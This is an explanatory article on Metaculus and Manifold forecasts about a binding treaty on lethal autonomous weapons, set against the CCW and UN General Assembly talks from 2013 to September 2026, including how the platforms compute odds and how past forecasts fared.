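# Forecasts of a binding treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons: the Metaculus and Manifold questions and the UN talks behind them

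## What would count as a treaty, and how forecasters bet on one

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. Many of those governments want a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates obligations for the states that join it. As of December 2026, none exists. Users of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, put odds on whether and when one will exist. Those odds are hard to interpret without knowing what event would settle the question, because "a treaty banning killer robots" could describe several.

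### The weapons and the rules proposed for them

The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person picks the target. It covers a munition that circles over an area until its software matches a vehicle to a stored profile, then dives on it. Read literally, it also covers a ship's automatic gun that tracks and fires on incoming missiles faster than a crew could, and few navies would give up such guns.

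The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has worked on the subject since 2017, spent years drafting a definition. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, which a former member of the US delegation wrote in August 2026, gives the version then under discussion: a combination of weapons and connected components able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. Because an autonomous weapon is a set of capabilities rather than a single object like a landmine, the definition has to cover sensors, software and communication links that may be far from the warhead. Delegations disagreed about whether it should cover only lethal systems. They also debated word order. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "functionally integrated" described the whole combination, but by August 2026 it described only the components.

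The GGE adopted a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye joined the consensus but said in a statement, also transcribed by the United Nations, that it considers the wording descriptive and that it does not prejudge later understandings. A future treaty could still define the weapons differently.

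A full ban would outlaw every weapon that meets the definition. Campaigners asked for something close to that when they started in 2013. The proposal with the most support today has two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting how armed forces may use the rest. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) would prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would regulate everything else.

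The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked the idea out in more detail in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The paper supports a prohibition, already in the GGE's draft, on using any system whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It would add a prohibition on systems triggered by a person's presence or proximity, or whose target profile represents a person. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful if armed forces tested them in realistic and variable surroundings, kept them under human judgement and control, and aimed them only at "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The last condition excludes objects whose status can change, such as a bus that carried troops in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes.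 Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was missing from the August draft.

A treaty that followed the ICRC's proposal would leave anti-missile guns and tank-hunting drones legal. It would clearly resolve a question about a "legally binding instrument" as YES, but anyone settling a question about a "ban" would have to decide whether a partial prohibition is enough. States could also adopt a binding protocol that only restates existing law and bans nothing new. The outcome of a forecasting question therefore depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it ends as YES or NO.

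### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty comes about in stages that can be years apart. States first adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start negotiating an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed one in October 2026. It would have given an expert group twenty-five days of meetings in 2027 and required a draft protocol in time for that year's annual CCW meeting, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

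States negotiate a draft and then adopt a final text, which does not yet bind anyone. A state then signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and later commits itself by ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

Under Articles 4 and 5 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), a party joins a protocol by notifying the UN Secretary-General that it consents to be bound, with no separate signature. The protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth such notice. A question that asked how many states will have "signed" would therefore fit a new CCW protocol badly.

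Two questions that sound alike can therefore have quite different odds. "Will states adopt a protocol by the end of 2028?" is more likely to resolve yes than "Will a protocol be in force by the end of 2028?", because under CCW rules a protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it. In practice the wait is longer. The UN's treaty register, *Chapter XXVI*, shows that the CCW itself took from October 1980 to December 1983 to go from adoption to entry into force. If a question also requires the United States, Russia or China to join, entry into force would not settle it, because each state chooses which protocols to accept.

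Headlines can make an early stage of the treaty process look like a later one. When the GGE finished its report in September 2026, the news agency AFP described nearly 130 countries agreeing on a text that defined the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Geo News ran the story as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which is easy to take for more than that. States had agreed on a set of elements "without prejudging its nature", a stage before even a negotiating mandate, and those elements could end up in a treaty or in a voluntary code of conduct.

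### Three routes to a treaty

The CCW can adopt a sixth protocol at its annual meeting or at the review conference it normally holds every five years. It decides by consensus, which a UN legal opinion cited by Human Rights Watch defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so one state can stop a text that 127 others accept. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia used that power in November 2026, when it refused to accept the word "negotiate". The route still appeals because the major military powers take part, so any protocol adopted would have at least their acquiescence. Those powers are also the most likely to object. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), another AFP report, describes the countries that have the technology, including the United States and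 Russia, as reluctant.

States can also start negotiations inside the CCW with a majority. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots pointed states to Article 8 of the Convention. According to its paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), any state or group of states can propose a protocol in writing, the Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views, and if 65 or more agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. This matches the Convention's text. Article 8(2) requires the agreement of a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. The invitation goes to "all States", including those outside the CCW.

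The harder issue is how such a conference would decide. Under Article 8(2)(b), additional protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and the 1980 conference adopted the Convention by consensus. On a strict reading, a majority can open the conference, but a single state can still block a protocol. On a looser reading, the phrase means only that a conference of states adopts the text under its own rules; the default in general treaty law is two thirds of the states present and voting. States adopted the protocols added since 1980 at ordinary consensus meetings, so no precedent settles the point. A government that wanted to block a protocol would certainly argue for the strict reading, which has some support in the wording.

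It is also not certain that 65 governments would say yes. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties, one more than needed, that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, and the former US delegate writing for Just Security thought that a majority likely exists. Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring team, gives a higher figure in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but that figure includes states outside the Convention. However, joining a group statement in Geneva is easier for a government than answering yes to a formal letter when Russia and the United States oppose the plan.

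The remaining route is to negotiate outside the CCW. The General Assembly can vote to convene a negotiating conference, as it did for nuclear weapons, or a group of willing states can run its own process, as Canada and its partners did for landmines and Norway and its partners for cluster munitions. All three negotiations allowed a two-thirds vote on substantive matters. Wan, Tefera and colleagues also stress in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the states in the cluster munitions talks committed to the goal before negotiating and worked to a two-year deadline.

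The states that build the weapons tend to stay away from such a process. A Just Security article warns that a treaty without them could fracture humanitarian law and make it harder for NATO allies to operate together. Human Rights Watch argues that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even among states that never join. The record on cluster munitions partly supports both views. As of 2022, Human Rights Watch knew of no reported use by any party to the convention since its adoption, but Wan and colleagues note that Russia and Ukraine, which are not parties, have both used the weapons openly. The outside route raises the odds of some treaty but does little to raise the odds of one that binds Russia or the United States.

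### How fast earlier treaties moved

| Instrument | Launch | Adoption | Months from launch to adoption | Entry into force | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | Early 1994 | October 1995 | About 20 | July 1998 | None (the US joined in 2009) |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 | March 1999 | US, Russia, China |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 | August 2010 | US, Russia, China |
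| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | December 2016 | July 2017 | 7 | January 2021 | All nuclear-armed states |

The starting dates involve some choice. The landmine count starts with Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenging other governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 and sign a ban. The cluster munitions count starts with the first conference in Oslo; counting from Norway's announcement the previous November would make it 18 months. The nuclear treaty count starts with the General Assembly's decision to convene negotiations. The laser protocol has no clear starting date, because delegates took up the subject during general preparations for the CCW's first review conference, whose expert group first met in early 1994.

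Only the laser protocol came out of a consensus forum. It is also the closest parallel in timing, since states banned the weapon before armies had fielded it widely, though Stop Killer Robots points out that autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The protocol is also narrow and covers a weapon that few armed forces thought they needed. The Pentagon had turned against blinding lasers weeks before states adopted the protocol without a vote.

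These durations are a poor guide to the chance of success, because every treaty in the table succeeded. In November 2007 the CCW gave its experts a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, but four years later its review conference failed to agree on the draft protocol. The durations are also measured only from launch, and the CCW talks on autonomous weapons went on for more than a decade without one. The probability of adoption by a given date is the probability of a launch early enough, multiplied by the probability that negotiators then finish in time. Even at the nuclear treaty's pace, meeting the Secretary-General's target of adoption by the end of 2026 would have required a launch by about May of that year.

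### How the two platforms produce a number

Metaculus asks users for probabilities and scores them on accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it shows a weighted median called the community prediction. The site keeps each user's latest forecast, orders the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the one in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. With a hundred forecasters, the newest forecast counts about nineteen times as much as the fiftieth. Using a median also limits the effect of extreme forecasts. If the median is 10%, one new forecast of 99% moves it no further than one of 30% would. Even with this weighting, when few people return to update their forecasts, the community prediction largely reflects what they thought when they last looked at the question.

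Manifold is a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the question resolves YES and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to profit by buying YES at 0.20 mana. Buying pushes the price up, so the price can serve as a probability. Traders mostly deal with an automated market maker, which holds a pool of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares. In the simplest version, the probability is n/(n + y), and each trade must leave the product y × n unchanged.

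Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, which puts the price of YES at 50%. A trader spends 100 mana on YES. The market maker turns the mana into 100 new shares of each kind, then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two share counts in the pool is back at 10,000. That leaves 50 YES and 200 NO in the pool and raises the price to 80%. If the pool held 1,000 of each, the same bet would move the price only to about 55%.

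In a small market, one person with a modest amount of play money can set the probability, and it stays there until somebody trades against it. People have little reason to do so when a question runs for years. A trader who thinks a market at 6% should be at 2% must tie up 94 mana, perhaps until the end of the decade, to earn 6 if the question resolves NO. Low prices on distant events can therefore stay too high. The user who wrote a Manifold question also normally decides how it resolves, whereas Metaculus leaves that to its own staff and moderators. Because "ban" is a loose word, a Manifold price partly reflects how traders expect that user to interpret it.

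## The forecasting questions and their odds, 2018 to 2026

Forecasters have published few odds on an autonomous weapons treaty. Metaculus has one long-running question about it, and Manifold had one small market. The other questions are about companies' promises or the weapons themselves. No odds turned up on the most direct question, whether states will adopt a binding instrument by a given date, so the existing figures need careful interpretation.

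### Company pledges in 2018

Anthony's *Of the top 10 AI companies* (2018), the oldest question, opened on Metaculus on 18 July 2018 and asked how many of those companies would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons. Forecasters had until 15 August to enter a number. The 96 people who took part gave a community forecast of 6.23 companies, and the question resolved on 15 November with an answer of 2.

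The opening date probably helps explain why the forecasts were so far off. On the same day, AI researchers published a pledge never to help build such weapons. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 2,400 individuals had signed it, including Elon Musk and the co-founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But researchers give up very little by signing, while a company that makes the same promise may lose military contracts. Forecasters seem to have treated researchers' enthusiasm as a guide to what their employers would do. Counting the governments that "support" a treaty can lead to a similar mistake.

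Another early question, Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, drew only 15 forecasters. They put the chance at 17%, and the question resolved No.

### Whether the United States will sign

The main treaty question is Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition...* (2021), which concerns lethal autonomous weapons and has a deadline of the start of 2031. It opened on 25 November 2021 and is due to close on 2 January 2031. Its title requires the United States to sign a treaty but not to ratify it. The phrase "Treaty on the Prohibition" fits a full ban better than the two-tier instrument that most supporters now want. A new CCW protocol would also fit the question poorly, since states do not sign these protocols.

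A copy of the page saved in December 2024 lists crule as the question's author and shows a median forecast of 11% and a mean of 15.7% from 46 forecasters. The higher mean suggests that a minority gave much higher forecasts. By October 2025 the community prediction was 5%, with 48 forecasters.

Some earlier forecasters probably lowered their numbers, because two newcomers could hardly have halved the figure. Under Metaculus's weighting, the two most recent of 48 forecasts carry about 16% of the total weight, which is only enough to move the median down by a few forecasts. The October copy records a change of two percentage points within a week, so at least one person was still forecasting. The page had twelve comments in both copies, so nobody seems to have explained the drop in public. No later figure turned up, so how forecasters reacted to the 2026 talks is unknown.

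The 5% is the chance that a treaty opens for signature in time, multiplied by the chance that the United States then signs it. The same 5% can therefore fit very different views of the talks. In a hypothetical example, one forecaster might give a treaty by 2030 a 50% chance and an American signature on it 10%, while another gives the treaty 10% and the signature 50%. The 5% implies only that the chance of a treaty is at least 5%.

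Past treaties support the first kind of forecaster. The United States stayed out of the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and it joined the CCW protocol on blinding lasers only thirteen years after states adopted it. So even if the United States accepted a protocol in 2028, this question could still resolve No.

Another forecast from December 2024 is harder to reconcile with that month's 11%. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty...* stood at 35% for 2030, though it requires two rivals, the United States and China, to sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and to do so a year sooner. The figures do not contradict each other, since a general AI treaty might contain only light monitoring, while a weapons ban would take away something armed forces want. Different people may also have answered the two questions. Still, anyone who held both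 views would have to believe that the United States and China were three times as likely to agree on AI development in general as the United States was to give up one class of weapon.

### A treaty for half the world's people

On Manifold, the user Martin Randall created a market that did not depend on the United States. *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* would resolve YES if states representing at least 50% of the human population signed such a treaty by the deadline. Randall linked to a campaign report that described progress in the GGE. The market stood at 38% with eight traders in a mirror copy of the site saved in September 2024, and at 29% with nine traders in a copy saved on 24 February 2025. The later copy gives the closing date as "Mar 23" without a year, which fits a price from early 2025.

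The population condition is stricter than it looks. One trader pointed out in the comments that China and India each have about 1.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people. If both stay out, the signatories would need 4 billion of the remaining 5.2 billion people, or 77%. The trader also gave figures for the United States (341 million), Russia (145 million) and the European Union (450 million). If the United States and Russia also stay out, the required share rises to 85%, and if the EU does too, it rises to 94%. If either China or India signed, states with half of the population outside those two countries would be enough.

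None of the large military powers had to sign, but a treaty without China and India would need nearly every other populous country to sign within weeks. So many countries rarely sign that quickly, because governments often take years to decide.

The rest of the discussion under the market was mostly about scope. Mark Ingraham, who had bet on NO, asked whether autonomous weapons included cluster bombs, cruise missiles, or artillery shells that find tanks with their own sensors. Ingraham argued that the treaty would be "huge" if any machine decision in an attack made a weapon autonomous. Randall replied that the word "new" was there to exclude existing treaties on landmines and cluster bombs. Neither of these two main commenters knew the process well. Ingraham wrongly claimed that no African countries were invited, which would make the population condition impossible to meet, and Randall called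 it a good point. The GGE is open to every party to the CCW, including South Africa and other African countries.

### Why 29% was too high

States signed no such treaty. No record turned up of how Randall resolved the market, but its criteria allow only NO. Two months after the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) was still urging governments to begin negotiating.

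A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. The February price scores (0.29 − 0)² = 0.084 and the September price scores 0.144. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

By that measure 0.084 looks respectable, and the score cannot show that the price was wrong. Events with a true probability of 29% do not happen 71% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly gives 29% to each of many such events will average a score of about 0.206. The argument that the price was wrong depends on what traders could have known in February 2025.

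Traders could have known that no negotiations existed. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 166 votes in favour, but it provided only for informal talks limited to two days. *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for restrictions on weapons, explains that this limit came after opponents pushed hard against any discussion outside the CCW. The talks took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, seven weeks after the market's deadline. The nuclear weapons treaty, the quickest of the earlier agreements, took seven months from launch to adoption. For the market to resolve YES, states would have had to start negotiations, finish a text and collect signatures covering 4 billion people in 27 days, so a fair price was well under 1%.

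Thin trading explains a good part of the error. Between the two copies, the market gained one trader, and the amount of mana displayed, apparently the total traded, rose from 83 to 133. Suppose the difference was a single bet of 50 mana on NO. Under the simplest version of Manifold's pricing formula, that bet moves the price from 38% to 29% if the pool is equivalent to about 174 shares of each kind at even odds. In a pool of that size, a trader could have pushed the price from 29% to 10% with about 250 mana and made a profit of about 53 mana when the market resolved NO.

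A trader could have removed most of the error with 250 mana and made a profit of 53 mana, a return of 21% in four weeks. The deadline was too close for the error to be explained by traders' reluctance to tie up their money for years, the usual explanation for high prices on unlikely events. Any newcomer could have made the trade, since Manifold gave 1,000 mana to anyone who opened an account. But the reward was small and in play money, and apparently nobody looked. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog series on forecasting, describes a market on Iran's leadership in which several thousand people had invested $6 million. An obvious error in that market would attract a trader within minutes.

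The lack of traders explains why the price stayed at 29%, but it explains less about why the early traders left it so high. The starting price may be part of the reason. If the market opened at 50%, a net 98 mana of bets on NO would have brought it to 29% in a pool of the size just assumed, and the figure would reflect the starting price as much as anyone's judgement. The early traders may also have been too optimistic, as a larger group was in 2018, when 96 forecasters overestimated company pledges by a factor of three.

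### Questions about the weapons themselves

Metaculus users have shown more interest in what the weapons will do than in treaties about them. Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* drew 124 forecasters and had a community prediction of 38%. It resolved no in January 2025, according to *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. The same article gives a Metaculus forecast of 75% that "slaughterbots", small autonomous drones that hunt people, will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That forecast had been 68% in December 2024 and 80% in October 2025. In Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous...* (2025), 17 forecasters gave a median date of May 2031 for the first G-20 country to have lethal AI weapons that work without a human in the loop. The middle half of the distribution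 ran from April 2029 to July 2037.

Only three yes-or-no questions have a known outcome, too few to show that forecasters on this subject tend to expect too much to happen. Their odds were 17%, 29% and 38%, and all three ended in No. If those odds had been exactly right and the events independent, the chance of that result would still have been 0.83 × 0.71 × 0.62, or about 37%. The February 2025 odds were too high given the diplomatic calendar, but the other two may have been reasonable.

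### Deadlines at the end of 2026 and 2028

The Secretary-General's target made the end of 2026 the natural deadline for a forecasting question. Repeated searches found no odds for a multilateral ban or moratorium by that date, so there is no forecast to compare with the outcome. Such a question may well exist on one of these sites or elsewhere.

*Autonomous weapons regulated by international treaty before 2029* (2026), on a little-known site about American politics and prediction markets, is the question that best matches what diplomats are discussing. It resolves YES if the General Assembly, the CCW or a similarly authoritative multilateral body adopts a binding treaty, protocol or convention that specifically regulates lethal autonomous weapons before 1 January 2029. Voluntary guidelines and non-binding resolutions do not count. Adoption is enough, without signatures or ratifications, and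 a two-tier instrument would qualify because the treaty only has to regulate the weapons. The question could resolve YES even if the United States, Russia and China all refused to join the treaty. If a group of willing states adopted a treaty at their own conference, though, forecasters might dispute whether the conference counted as a "similarly authoritative" body.

The page shows no odds and no recent trades. Its background text, last updated on 2 March 2026, gives a pessimistic timeline, with treaties on emerging technologies typically taking a decade or more. That is about right counting from the first discussions, but the earlier weapons treaties took only seven to twenty months from the start of negotiations to adoption.

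### What specialists predicted in writing

Specialists who followed the talks mostly wrote down their expectations without probabilities, so these forecasts cannot be graded with a Brier score. The better ones include reasons, which a market price does not.

The most detailed is Mei Ching Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published on 1 October 2025. Liu argued that even if everything went well, negotiations "could only realistically begin after 2026", because the GGE would first have to agree on the elements of an instrument and report to the CCW's review conference, and review conferences normally meet in November or December. Liu also doubted that the GGE would reach consensus, because delegations still disagreed about how to define the weapons and how to describe human control over them.

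The argument about dates was correct, and it did not depend on guessing any government's intentions. Liu was too pessimistic about consensus, since the GGE agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. Liu had considered a consensus report that recommended negotiations, a report that listed elements without full agreement, and a report with no elements. The GGE instead agreed on the elements and left open what kind of instrument they were for.

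A 2025 paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, predicted that certain states would keep blocking consensus on a negotiating mandate: "Such a mandate will not be agreed under the CCW". This claim is stronger than Liu's because it has no end date, and it was still correct after the November 2026 conference. It does not rule out a treaty, however. The paper also noted growing agreement among many countries on the substance, which a process outside the CCW could use.

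The optimistic forecast came from Mark Leon Goldberg, a journalist who had covered the UN for nearly twenty years. After two days of reporting on UN talks, evidently the May 2025 meeting in New York, he wrote in *The UN Has a Rare Shot at Reducing the Risks of AI in Warfare* that a binding treaty was "very much within reach". Officials from 96 countries attended that meeting, and a reporter there would have heard many of them ask for rules. But "within reach" specifies no date or probability, so nothing that has happened since can prove it wrong. It is also compatible with Liu's forecast if the treaty comes after 2026.

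By 2026 some specialists had become more pessimistic. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, pointed to the international summits on military AI, which produce only voluntary declarations. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 Seoul declaration, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its declaration. Governments reluctant to sign voluntary declarations are unlikely to agree to a binding treaty soon.

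The number of declared supporters, however, grew. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. That figure fits both Goldberg's optimism and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's pessimism, because most CCW members support negotiations but the CCW decides by consensus.

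## The talks from 2013 to September 2026

The specialists who doubted that a treaty would come by 2026 could draw on a long record of talks, which began in a human rights forum. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked governments to halt the development and testing of "lethal autonomous robots" until they had discussed them internationally. According to Creutz's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), governments preferred to treat the weapons as an arms control matter. In November 2013 the CCW parties agreed to take up the subject. The choice of forum had lasting consequences because the CCW needs consensus, while the Human Rights Council can act by majority vote.

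Informal meetings of experts followed in April 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). A review conference in December 2016 then created the GGE. The chair drafts a report after each session and the parties adopt it by consensus, so any one government can block it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They confirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to these weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

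Many governments wanted the next review conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, to open negotiations. The conference agreed only that the GGE would keep working. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists two five-day sessions that year. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty. Russia argued that existing law was enough. American delegates pointed to possible benefits of the weapons, such as greater precision, and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

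### The 2026 target and the GGE's mandate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). His July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the 2026 deadline in a joint appeal to world leaders.

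The deadline was not binding on any state. A Secretary-General can recommend a treaty, but neither the Secretary-General nor the ICRC can order governments to negotiate one. According to Creutz, the year 2026 was chosen because weapons development was expected to outpace any attempt to govern it after that.

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE until the 2026 review conference to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. Even if the group met that deadline, it would produce only the elements of an agreement in the year Guterres wanted a finished treaty.

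The phrase "without prejudging its nature" made the mandate possible because it left room for either a voluntary agreement or a binding one. Austria could work on the text as a draft treaty, while Russia and the United States worked on it as a statement of how existing law applies, and neither side had to concede anything by attending. Even Türkiye offered to join the consensus in September 2026, although its delegate said in the same statement that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis for one. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye considered the qualifiers about the text's legal nature "essential" to its joining.

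Because the mandate did not include the word "treaty", agreement on the text would be little evidence of agreement on a treaty. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article in a journal of military ethics, dismissed the mandate as "weak and without ambition". That criticism is fair if the aim was a treaty by 2026, but a mandate containing the word "treaty" would probably have failed, as one had in 2021.

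The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and revised it from session to session. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had met formally for thirty days over three years. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS included the usual caveat that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so delegations could still object to any paragraph in the final week.

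### The General Assembly votes

Austria and various co-sponsors also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on it in December. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
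|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | No vote found by 5 December | – |

In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of governments and others. The 2024 resolution set up the two days of informal talks in New York and noted calls for a two-tier approach. In 2025 the Assembly called on CCW parties to complete the GGE's elements with a view to future negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth resolution, which expresses concern about the weapons' "negative consequences and impact", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. I found no breakdown of the votes against it or the abstentions.

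Votes in favour fell from 164 to 152 in 2023, probably more because of attendance than a change of opinion, since ten fewer states voted in the full Assembly, three days before Christmas. The American vote in 2025 matters more, because the United States had not opposed either of the earlier resolutions and now voted with Russia against a text that mentioned negotiations. In May 2026, Creutz thought it was unclear whether the United States had moved closer to Russia's rejection of any new regulation.

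A large majority in New York is weak evidence that a treaty is near, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and a government can support more discussion without wanting a treaty. Many supporters also preferred to keep the work in Geneva. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that most states at the May 2025 talks still regarded the CCW as the best forum for the time being. New York offered a broader agenda, including human rights and the use of autonomous weapons by police, which fall outside the CCW's focus on war.

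### The text of 4 September 2026

The GGE's final session opened on 31 August. On the last evening the chair suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice of keeping the official date unchanged while talks run over. The report is dated 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The figure of 128 is the CCW's entire membership. By the final morning, only 53 states had spoken in their own name at the session's formal meetings, according to Automated Decision Research.

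**What counts as an autonomous weapon.** Paragraph 25 of the report describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening, in a way that results in loss of life.

This wording settled two disputes that Bruun and colleagues describe from the 2025 sessions. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a system to count only if it could identify, select and engage targets, because they feared a looser test would cover guided missiles. Most other states thought selecting a target already includes identifying it. The final text lists all three functions. Most states also wanted to delete the word "lethal" so that the rules would cover weapons that only injure people or destroy objects, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it.

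The text kept the reference to loss of life, but the chair limited its effect. Before the report was adopted, he stated for the record that the criterion is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can kill therefore qualifies even when its user sends it against an empty radar station.

The chair also explained that the characterisation excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". Officers who launch a weapon at a particular formation of tanks have chosen the targets themselves, so the exclusion applies. The characterisation still covers a weapon that officers set to search for tanks and select which ones to attack.

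The phrase "operating together" replaced earlier wording about functional integration. The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the old wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. The new wording could cover sensors and software that only might contribute to an attack, and some states would then have to review the legality of those sensors and software as parts of a weapon. Sari doubts that this breadth was intended, but does not think it is necessarily a flaw.

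By 2025 most delegations supported the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but disagreed about whether existing law requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implies a duty of human control. The United States saw control and judgement as useful ways to comply with the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves.

The September text comes closer to Austria's position. Human Rights Watch reads it as affirming that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and the American delegate praised its explanation of why they are necessary. The text also describes how people exercise control, which Italy's delegate said could be direct or indirect. Türkiye accepted these paragraphs on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Türkiye holds that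 a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within limits a person approved beforehand.

The chair, the United States and Türkiye all spoke of "control and human judgment". In that word order, "human" describes only "judgment". A government could argue that a timer or a geographical boundary in the software counts as control, even if nobody is watching the weapon.

**Prohibitions and restrictions.** France's delegate said the text keeps the two-tier structure. Human Rights Watch says it restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Other provisions cover legal reviews, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. Several paragraphs use "must", but Türkiye said it read them as restating each state's existing obligations. On that reading, the paragraph on legal reviews creates no new duty for Türkiye to review new weapons, because Türkiye has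 not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires such reviews.

### What governments gave up to reach consensus

The July draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) valued that paragraph because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, it put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The final text drops all four terms. By the chair's account, it now requires only that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is a lower standard, because an operator may know how a weapon usually behaves without being able to establish why it selected a particular vehicle.

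According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and its scope narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The narrower scope matters most outside war, where human rights law sets much stricter limits on killing. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

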